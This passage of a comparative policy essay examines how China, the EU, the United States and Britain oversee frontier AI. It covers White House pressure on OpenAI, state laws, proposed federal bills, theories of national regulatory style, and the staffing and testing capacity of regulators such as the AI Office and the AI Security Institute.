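Next, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). No statute obliged OpenAI to agree, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its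 best products for two weeks. The subtitle of the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications", fits this case.

The administration has since obtained more promises from AI companies through an accord announced on 29 September. The vice president then praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists the vice president and the Treasury Secretary among the task force's members. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the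 month and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The audits themselves have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can investigate "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A company that advertises careful safety testing but skips it may be deceiving its customers. The agency can punish a company for breaking a safety promise, but it has no general power to require companies to make such promises. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News.

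In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and disclose whether they used outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every three months, they must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California can therefore require information about models still in the laboratory, which the EU may not be able to do.

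New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers of the same size and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not protect whistleblowers. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue. Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved, goes further by requiring outside evaluation. Neither California nor New York can block a release under its law.

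The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, since a president can't repeal them by order. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. Trump then created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. According to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would have temporarily overridden some state laws.

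The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a compromise offered by OpenAI, under which Congress would write the main contents of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. In July the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

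By December the leading proposals had dropped pre-emption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
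- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
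- The revised FRONTIER Act, now from the Democrat Lori Trahan without Obernolte, would set no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it would leave the testing to independent organisations.

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take control, but Trump can veto the bills they pass.

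### Britain

Britain has no AI statute either. Prabhakar and colleagues describe a system in which existing regulators apply their own laws to AI. In January 2026, for example, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X after users made sexualised images of people with its chatbot, Grok. Ofcom could do so because the Online Safety Act covers illegal content on social media. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but it gives Ofcom no general authority to examine whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but no such law had followed by August 2026.

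Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, or escape human control, and it tries to break their safeguards. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the department responsible for technology, and renamed it in 2025. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it wrote for running such tests.

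The institute is not a regulator. Companies give it early access voluntarily, and it does not certify models as safe. If its staff found a dangerous capability a week before a launch, they could warn the company and tell ministers. Ministers could ask the company to wait, but no AI law gives them the power to require it. Under the National Security and Investment Act they can block a foreign takeover of a British AI company, but not the release of a model.

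CAISI's formal position is much the same. Its requests carry more weight because the department it belongs to also controls exports and most of the leading Western developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California.

### One model under four systems

Suppose that the companies in Beijing, Paris and San Francisco, and a fourth in London, have built the same model. Each used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, has revenue above $500 million, and plans to release a chatbot based on it to the public in its home country on 1 March 2027. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

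The Paris company has to notify the Commission first, probably during training. The San Francisco company starts including the model in its quarterly summaries for California. The Beijing company may need an ethics review. The London company has no obligations to its government.

Over the winter the Beijing company puts its 1,000 test questions to the chatbot, applies to the local CAC office and waits. The questions are mostly about what the chatbot may say, so the chatbot could pass without anyone learning how well it hacks. The American and British companies are more likely to learn this from their governments if they volunteer their models, because the NSA tests for hacking and it is one of the main things CAISI and the British institute look for. The Paris company has to assess the risk itself. If it has signed the code, it also gives the AI Office a report on the model around launch.

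Suppose officials in all four places hear about the hacking in February. The CAC can refuse the filing. Lutnick can send another letter, which would cut off foreign users immediately and might again take the model offline for everyone. The Commission would probably have to wait for the launch and then begin a formal procedure, with an appeal to follow. The British institute can advise the London company to delay.

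All four companies launch anyway, and in April criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network for a week, though nobody dies. If the Paris company has signed the code, it has two days to report the disruption. The San Francisco company may not have to tell California, because the state sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Beijing company must cut off the criminals once it discovers them and inform the authorities. In London the hospitals have to report the attack, but the developer has no equivalent duty.

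| | China | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The CAC, by not accepting the filing | The Commission, mostly after launch | No licensing body; the Commerce Department can use export controls | Nobody, under any AI law |
| When does the state first see the model? | At filing, before public launch | Notice at the computing threshold; a report around launch; access on demand | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the company agrees | Before launch, if the company agrees |
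| Which risks do the tests cover? | 31 categories, mostly about content | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | NSA: hacking. CAISI: national security risks. State laws: catastrophic risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| Who does the testing? | The company; regulators review the results | The company, with outside evaluators under the code; the Commission can run its own tests | The company; CAISI and the NSA by agreement | The company; the AI Security Institute by agreement |
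| What are the penalties? | Warnings, suspension and limited fines; more under statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York; prison for wilful breaches of export controls | None for the model itself; up to 10% of revenue for online safety breaches |
| Can the company go to court? | Against a state agency, in principle; not against a party office | Yes, in the EU's courts | Yes, against state penalties; hardly at all against export controls | Yes, against regulators such as Ofcom; the institute makes no binding decisions |
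| What happens to the hacking model on 1 March? | It launches if the CAC has accepted the filing | It launches, and the Commission may act later | It launches unless the Commerce Department steps in | It launches unless the company takes the institute's advice |

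## The view that national regulatory traditions explain the differences

Officials often regulate a new technology in ways they learned from older ones. A ministry that has licensed newspapers for decades will probably think of licensing chatbots, and a lawyer who has spent a career suing chemical companies knows how to sue an AI company. Political scientists first developed this explanation by studying factories.

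### Negotiation and lawsuits

Vogel (1986), in *National styles of regulation*, compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States and did not find that American rules and lawsuits got clearly better results than British bargaining. Melnick (1986), reviewing the book in *Exceptional Regulation*, found it odd that American regulation was far more stringent and adversarial than Western Europe's, since scholars usually described Americans as attached to the free market and suspicious of big government.

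Robert Kagan, another political scientist, calls the American style "adversarial legalism". People fight over policy through formal legal claims, and the parties and their lawyers drive the process more than judges or officials do. In the opening chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters*, he compares asbestos claims in the Netherlands and the United States. Dutch workers suffered asbestos-related diseases at five to ten times the American rate in the 1970s and 1980s. But they filed fewer than ten lawsuits between 1981 and 1991, relying instead on a public compensation programme. Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992.

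Each of the book's ten case studies follows a multinational company that does the same kind of business in the United States and in at least one other rich democracy. One chapter compares how car plants get air pollution permits in the United States and Germany. Because the company and its business are the same in each country, differences in its experience should come from the legal systems. With some exceptions, companies spent much more money and time dealing with the American system. Kagan concludes, more tentatively, that this system often protected the public no better.

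Kagan traces this style to a constitution that divides power and to a long-standing distrust of big government and big business. When Congress passed a wave of environmental, consumer and anti-discrimination laws between 1964 and 1972, reformers feared that companies would capture the new regulators, while companies feared hostile treatment from them. Both sides wanted detailed statutes and the right to go to court, and Congress included both in the laws.

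Kagan sorts methods of regulation by how formal they are and who controls them. He wrote long before ChatGPT, so the AI examples in the table are not his.

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials control the process** | Expert or political judgment: the British institute's model tests | Bureaucratic legalism: filing in China, fines in the EU |
| **The parties share control** | Negotiation or mediation: the White House accord with AI companies | Adversarial legalism: xAI's lawsuit against Colorado |

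If Vogel is right, we would expect Britain to oversee AI through quiet discussions between experts and companies, and the AI Security Institute largely works that way. But unlike Britain's pollution inspectors, who could prosecute a factory that ignored them, the institute has no power to prosecute.

Kagan's theory implies that Americans will end up in court over AI, and they have. Copyright owners had filed more than 70 lawsuits by the end of 2025, according to Xiaotong Sun in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026). The Trump administration also set up a task force to sue the states. Kagan thought that the content of countries' rules would converge more easily than their procedures, which fits the overlap CSIS found between American state bills and the European code. The procedures still differ, because California has to ask a court to impose a penalty,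 while the European Commission imposes the fine itself.

Federal oversight of frontier models fits the theory badly. The unpublished testing framework and the White House's request to OpenAI look more like the regulation Vogel describes in Britain than the regulation he describes in America. Kagan's partial answer is that litigation is so expensive and frightening that Americans settle most disputes informally, and that some areas of policy largely escape it. That's fair, but it means his theory explains American copyright disputes better than it explains American frontier regulation.

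### Bradford's three models

Vogel and Kagan mostly explain how governments regulate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, also tries to explain what governments want to protect. *Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024) describes a market-driven model in the United States, a rights-driven model in the EU and a state-driven model in China. Bradford attributes these models to different economic theories, political ideologies and cultural identities.

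According to Bradford, American policymakers believe that government intervention makes markets less efficient and threatens individual liberty. They saw the early internet as a source of prosperity and political freedom, so they shielded platforms from liability for what users posted, enforced competition law lightly and passed few privacy laws. National security is the exception, and she notes that even believers in this model expect the government to work with companies on cybersecurity. For frontier AI, this implies no general federal law but some intervention on hacking, which is close to what the White House ordered in June 2026.

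European policymakers weigh free speech against other fundamental rights, such as privacy and human dignity. They also want a fair market, which they think requires elected governments to steer technology. According to Bradford, Americans tend to worry that governments don't understand technology, while Europeans tend to worry that technology companies don't understand constitutional democracy. People who think as the Europeans do would want a broad law with particular attention to uses such as hiring, where a bad system can violate someone's rights.

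The Chinese leadership wants technological dominance, social stability and control over what citizens say to one another. For years it regulated technology companies lightly, and in return they monitored and censored their users. When it decided that the largest companies had grown too powerful, it used competition law against Alibaba and Tencent. In a 2025 talk, Bradford called AI a "double-edged sword" for Beijing, according to Silverchair's *PS25 Recap The Global Battle to Regulate Technology*. Facial recognition helps the state watch people, but a chatbot may write things that the censors forbid. That risk would explain why the tests for filing are mostly about content.

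Bradford claims that each government tends to fall back on its own principles when it faces a hard trade-off. She does not claim that America always favors markets or that the state controls everything in China.

Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, accepts the Chinese model but thinks Bradford exaggerates the difference between the other two. On China, Huq draws on the political scientist Minxin Pei, who traces digital surveillance back to the *baojia* system, which imperial officials used for census-taking, tax collection and policing. The Communist Party built its own security bureaucracies, which were watching about 3.5 of every 1,000 people before digital tools were common, and the new technology helped them do this work better. This history is good evidence for the explanation from tradition because it identifies the organisations that continued a practice from one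 period to the next. The CAC is a more recent example, since it policed websites before it policed chatbots.

The American and European traditions are harder to characterise. Huq points out that public money helped build Silicon Valley, and that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making chips. Colorado's 2024 AI law sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. European integration began as an economic project, and its early treaties did not mention individual rights. GDPR enforcement has also been weak. Five years after the law took effect, national authorities had not yet decided roughly 85% of the complaints they had received. According to Chun and colleagues, the AI Act started as a product-safety law, and the European Parliament added fundamental rights despite pressure from the Commission. A rights tradition may explain why the Parliament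 wanted them, but it does not explain the Commission's resistance.

Huq also complains that a "central tendency" is hard to disprove, because a defender can always call an American subsidy or a European spyware scandal an exception. Bradford's defenders can reply that every model simplifies, and that critics need a better one. Huq accepts this and suggests looking at states' interests instead of their ideas. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse finds much the same three-way split but traces it to political and industrial structure, describing the EU as a trade bloc without a dominant technology sector. Such a bloc bears less of the burden of strict rules, since most of the companies that must obey them are foreign. President Macron's lobbying for Mistral supports this reading, because he sought exemptions once France had a developer of its own to protect. However, the EU still passed the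 Act and put duties on Mistral too.

### Comparing the language of policy documents

Several researchers have compared policies by counting how often officials write about particular topics. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded European, American and Chinese documents from 2017 to 2024, together with standards from the engineering association IEEE, under six headings, including ethical principles and risk management. The results resemble Bradford's, with a rights-based EU, a market-driven United States and a state-centred China. Binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the Chinese mentions of regulatory approaches, and China's emphasis on it rose by 50% over the period. Among global issues, the European documents mentioned cross-border data most often (32.6% of mentions), and the American documents mentioned international cooperation most often (34.7%).

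These numbers support Bradford less than they seem to. Du already contrasts Western liberal democracies with "state-driven models like China" when stating the research problem, so Du had these categories before counting. The American documents include President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The finding that China favours binding legislation most is also odd, because the EU has an AI statute and China doesn't.

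Prenga (2024), in *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China*, used software to measure which words appear most often and which appear together in official documents, and found differences in vocabulary between the three. Topic models group words that tend to appear in the same documents into themes, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the themes beforehand, which avoids Du's problem. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) cites a topic-model comparison of Chinese, European and American policies that found different priorities in each. The paper itself applies a newer model, BERTopic, to EU documents published after 2018 to follow changes in the EU's approach.

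So governments do talk about AI differently, but one would expect this whether or not tradition is the cause. A bloc with few technology companies might write a lot about rights for the reason implied by Risse's argument. Translation is another difficulty, because a program may treat the two English words for *anquan* as different ideas.

### Parents, companies and Chinese norms

Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, object to the label "state-driven". They studied laws, technical standards, company policies and news reports on child protection and online content, and argue that companies and social groups help make Chinese norms in both areas.

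China began restricting children's use of online games in 2005, and officials later extended the same approach to video apps and generative AI. Chen and Xu attribute this mainly to parents' worries about addiction, which parents in other countries share. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and blocked them between 10 pm and 6 am. Tencent, the video company Kuaishou and several universities helped draft a 2022 standard for children's apps that use AI. The CAC's April 2023 draft of its generative AI rules called for providers to prevent addiction among all users, but the final version covers only minors.

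Content rules also reach well beyond politics. Chinese law restricts "undesirable" material such as gore, vulgarity and misleading headlines. In 2016 Beijing's internet regulator penalised a well-known news agency for promising in a headline that China would be an unrivalled cyber power by 2050, even though the headline did not attack the state.

In February 2024 a popular video blogger claimed to have found a Chinese child's homework in a Paris restaurant and offered to take it home. Journalists and internet users checked schools with the name written on the homework and found no such pupil, and the blogger admitted staging the story. The police punished her for spreading rumours, but she lost more when the main platforms permanently banned her, because her accounts had earned an estimated 20 million to 100 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu argue that the platforms were stricter than the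 law because advertisers don't want to appear next to fakes.

A defender of Bradford could accept nearly all of this. Bradford's model already includes companies that police their users for the state, and the blogger's platforms had to consider the police as well as advertisers. ByteDance announced its time limit within weeks of a new government restriction on children's gaming, during a wider crackdown on technology companies, so the limit was "voluntary" only in a loose sense. Chen and Xu acknowledge that social organisations work under heavy state influence, that the state imposes the political content rules, and that age checks work because the state issues everyone with an ID.

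Still, their cases show that parents and companies affect what officials choose to regulate. They don't show what happens when society wants something that the leadership opposes, since parents and officials both wanted children to spend less time online. Such a conflict would be easiest to find in politically sensitive areas, which Chen and Xu leave for separate study. Their evidence is also of limited use for frontier AI, because their cases include parents complaining about screen time but no comparable public pressure over whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

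### Change within each regime

Wenlong Li, whose argument Sun summarises, argues that the three labels hide conflict and change within each regime, as well as the gap between rules and enforcement. Sun's own account gives many examples. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The Parliament and the member states' governments restored some of the duties the Commission wanted to cut, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented. The US Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and nearly 40 states considered AI legislation that year. Li calls the influence of California's laws the "New California Effect".

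Sun nonetheless thinks each regime has kept to the broad lines that Bradford described, and a defender would say that a label for a tradition is only supposed to capture those. But a company can't use the label "rights-driven" to predict which duties it will have next year, because the label describes the EU equally well before and after the EU postponed many of them.

China's borrowing from abroad is also hard for this view to explain. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 closely resembles the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it lets people ask to see or delete their data, covers foreign companies that serve people in the country, and allows fines based on turnover. Chun and colleagues describe China's AI policy as a hybrid, with central direction like the EU's and separate rules for particular uses, as in the United States. If Chinese officials choose among foreign rules, China's own regulatory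 tradition can't fully explain the rules they adopt.

Defenders can best reply that a country can import a rule and use it for its own purposes. Mark Jia, a law scholar whom Huq cites, argues that the party-state adopted privacy law mainly to increase its legitimacy, by presenting itself as the protector of people's data against companies. The law restrains companies much more tightly than it restrains the state. On this view, tradition explains whether a borrowed rule mainly protects people from companies or from the state, even if its wording came from the EU.

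American policy has changed too fast for any fixed tradition to explain. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that opposed creating a federal AI regulator. The administration's testing scheme and the export controls on Anthropic followed within three months. Bradford's own forecast, in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (2023), was that the United States was turning against its market-driven model. Bradford cited a 2020 survey in which 72% of American adults said social media companies had too much political power. The public went on worrying over the next few years, but federal policy mostly moved toward that model.

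Her defenders can point out that the changes stayed within a fairly narrow range. Congress passed no general AI law under either president, and both relied on security powers and promises from companies. Kagan's theory explains the changes better, since a government that divides power so widely will often act by executive order, and the next president can revoke an order in a day. But neither theory explains the timing of Trump's turn in 2026.

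The MONITOR Act would be a clearer test of Bradford's model. If Congress made federal approval compulsory, it would be hard to keep calling American policy market-driven.

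## The view that state capacity matters more than the text of the law

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the new regulator could refuse to approve a model on its first day, but it would have no staff who could judge which models to refuse. Staff would have to test each model, interpret the results, and check months later that the company was keeping its promises. Political scientists who emphasise state capacity think that what regulation achieves depends more on this work than on the wording of the Act.

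However strict a rule sounds, it changes what a company does only if officials can see what the company is doing, understand it, and act on it. Officials who can fine a developer 3% of its turnover but can't recognise a dangerous model will probably never impose the fine. On this view, governments regulate frontier AI differently mainly because their agencies can do different things.

### What a regulator needs

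Dividing state capacity into information, expertise, money, authority and coordination is useful because a government can have plenty of one and little of another.

Companies hold nearly all the information about frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that they disclose little about where they get training data, how they secure their models, what they test before release, and what happens afterwards. The report, which California's governor had requested, recommended "trust but verify". Companies would publish more, and the state would protect whistleblowers, shield outside evaluators from legal action, and collect reports of harm after release, much as medicines regulators do. Two of these ideas later appeared in S.B. 53.

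Officials also need the expertise to interpret this information. If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Someone without experience of such tests can't tell which. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators who know much less than the companies tend to defer to them, so the rules come to suit the companies even if nobody is corrupt.

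Regulators need steady funding to pay for staff and for the computing power to run tests. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls from 2022, yet Congress never gave the bureau enough money to enforce them properly, and its staff worked on outdated computer systems. In June 2026 the same department took two Anthropic models offline with a letter, which cost almost nothing, whereas tracking chips through resellers in dozens of countries is expensive every year.

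Authority means being able to demand documents, test a model or stop a release. What the authority covers also matters. Ball wants governments to supervise companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. Some rules based on the computing power used in training would also have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

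Coordination matters because no single agency knows everything relevant about a general-purpose model. If the NSA finds that a model can hack into power stations, the officials responsible for the electricity grid need to know. The same problem can arise within one institution. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, so one team supervises the service while the AI Office supervises the model. The researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose argument Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, wants the two teams to share their risk assessments.

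In one respect, regulating frontier AI requires less state capacity than regulating older industries did. A food inspectorate has to visit thousands of kitchens, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Ball therefore thinks a state could track frontier development without a large increase in capacity, although tracking all the later uses of AI would be far harder.

### How Chinese officials learned the technology

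Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that China's regulators built much of their capacity by regulating. Under the "small, fast, flexible" method, officials need to learn about only one technology at a time. Each rule also creates tools for the next, which Sheehan calls "regulatory scaffolding".

The algorithm registry, which dates from the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, is the best example. When Chinese companies rushed to build rivals to ChatGPT, the CAC already had a database, a form with questions about training data, and companies used to filling it in. A regulator that began with chatbots would have had to set all this up while companies were releasing products.

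Officials learned the rest in meetings with companies. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn the same way if the government expanded CAISI's joint testing with developers.

Writing in the state-run China Daily, the Beijing law professor Zhang Linghan defends the Chinese method in similar terms (*Progressive AI regulation*, 2026). Zhang argues that good governance may depend less on a grand design than on the capacity to respond to new risks and refine the tools. Zhang also points out that the rules on synthetic content make the service provider responsible for its technology suppliers and its users. This saves the state much work, because the CAC can supervise hundreds of providers and leave them to supervise hundreds of millions of users.

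Sheehan's account fits the record, but so do other explanations. Filing may have become faster because companies learned how to pass, or because leaders in Beijing had come to care more about growth. Four years of meetings may also have left officials better informed about companies' problems, more sympathetic to the companies, or both. Ball, drawing on economists who study regulators' incentives, writes that companies often capture their regulators simply through regular contact.

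Learning by doing also works best when mistakes are small. Zhang presents it as a strength that China's rules respond to "concrete and observable risks" instead of hypothetical ones. Officials can learn about fake news from past cases, but they can't safely learn about engineered pandemics this way. They would have to decide to prepare for such risks in advance, and even if China's officials could do so, they may not have.

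### Staff, money and access in the West

The EU, by contrast, passed a comprehensive law first and then hired people to enforce it. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave these figures after a member of the European Parliament asked, following the news about Mythos, whether the EU was technically able to enforce its rules.

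Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But at the end of September the New York Times reported about 40 people in the safety unit. The new staff may not have arrived, may have joined other units, or may partly have been people the Commission already had. About 40 specialists on frontier safety is the safest estimate for late 2026.

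The think tank Pour Demain considers the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Senior hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that when the office had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, though it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments are competing for the same few people, so recruiting from the institute gave Brussels expertise that London lost.

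Even with a small staff, the AI Office has begun to use its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The office can also interview company staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

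Britain's institute has less authority but more testers. In 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. That December it published a report drawing on its research on more than 30 frontier systems. CAISI is smaller. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, though CAISI can also draw on other parts of the government, including the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

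None of these bodies can match what companies pay. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. A frontier company may pay a good researcher several times as much once shares are included. Ball accepts that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can be obstacles, but notes that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, recruited well, because some experts will accept lower pay to work in public service.

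| | EU AI Office | Britain's AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Over 140, including about 40 on AI safety (2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | Small technical team |
| **Money** | Inadequate, according to Pour Demain | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) |
| **Access to models** | Can demand it | By agreement | By agreement |

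So the European Commission has legal authority but rather few testers, while the British government employs testers who lack that authority. But the text of the law still matters. If the AI Act's exemption for testing covers the hacking incidents of July 2026, the Commission would have no case even if it hired 400 more engineers. More staff would help it detect such incidents, but only a change in the law would clearly allow it to punish those responsible.

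Capacity is also partly a political choice. The AI Act is hard to enforce this year because the Commission is short of staff, but it employs roughly 32,000 people and could find 120 more for frontier AI if its leaders thought the matter urgent enough. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk, they had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because they feared the economic cost if other countries did not follow.

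### Two attempts to measure readiness

Two groups of researchers tried in 2026 to compare how ready governments are to regulate AI.

Prabhakar and colleagues examined the policies of eight jurisdictions while developing a scoring system with 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. Each criterion has several parts, and an evaluator scores each part from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision), citing the passage that justifies the score. An item without enough evidence either way is "not scorable" and is left out of the average. This rule matters for China, where officials publish less about enforcement.

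The framework does not yet rank jurisdictions. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would score 2. A ranking would depend heavily on the weights. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, and "institutional capacity and authority" is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for one-thirtieth. Anyone who thinks capacity matters most would want to give it far more weight.

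The other study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026), does have results. It assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose secretary-general used to be a deputy head of the CAC. Contributors came from universities, research groups and companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which China's rules cover. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a channel for reporting AI incidents. Based on the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D) on each of 22 indicators. They treat the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

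| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent checks on compliance | Over 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

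The capacity view would predict this pattern. Writing a standard is comparatively easy, and most of the countries have done it. Controlling how companies deploy AI takes authority and skilled people, and only about five countries have stable arrangements for that. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the rest, which suggests that money helps. But the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the three poorer ones, so income can't be the whole explanation, though three countries are too few to prove much. The study doesn't score or rank countries overall, so it can't settle whether China is readier than the United States.

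The way the researchers assigned the tiers also limits how well the tiers measure capacity. One question is whether a government has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, and £66 million and £66,000 would both count as "yes". A country can reach tier A for adversarial testing if its institutions have published two kinds of test results, and at least some of these can come from company reports. The United States could therefore get credit for testing that Anthropic and OpenAI do themselves, even if no official could repeat it. EU law counts towards the results of France, Germany and Italy, although all three rely on the same 40 or so people in Brussels to oversee frontier models.

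When evidence is missing, Prabhakar and colleagues would mark an item as not scorable, whereas Qiao and colleagues answer "no" if they find nothing in the sources they searched. The second method therefore penalises secretive governments, including any that regulate competently in private. But a secretive government that publishes impressive rules and ignores them could still do well on indicators that require only a rule. Qiao and colleagues partly address this by requiring records of real investigations or suspensions for many of the top tiers, though a single suspension since 2024 can satisfy a question as fully as ten would.

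Watching regulators work would provide better evidence. For instance, researchers could give several agencies the same model with a hidden dangerous ability and see which agencies found it and how long they took.

### Why a capable state may still regulate badly

China's central agencies may be much more capable than the rest of its system. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in 2023 that observers overrate China's technological power because they look at what it invents rather than how widely its economy adopts inventions. Using an international innovation index from 2020, he calculated that China's average rank was about 14th on measures of innovation but only about 47th on measures of diffusion. Ding compares this with the Soviet Union after the Second World War, whose scientific achievements impressed foreigners while much of its industry was slow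 to adopt new technology.

Ding writes about economic growth and national power, but the argument extends to regulation, because safety methods also have to spread. Engineers in Beijing may know how to test an AI agent long before a provincial official or a hospital manager does. This is a serious problem for overseeing how AI is used, but a smaller one for overseeing frontier developers, who are few and mostly in large cities. Ding's figures also predate ChatGPT. Mobile payments and electric cars have spread quickly in China, though a shopper can download an app more easily than a factory can reorganise its work.

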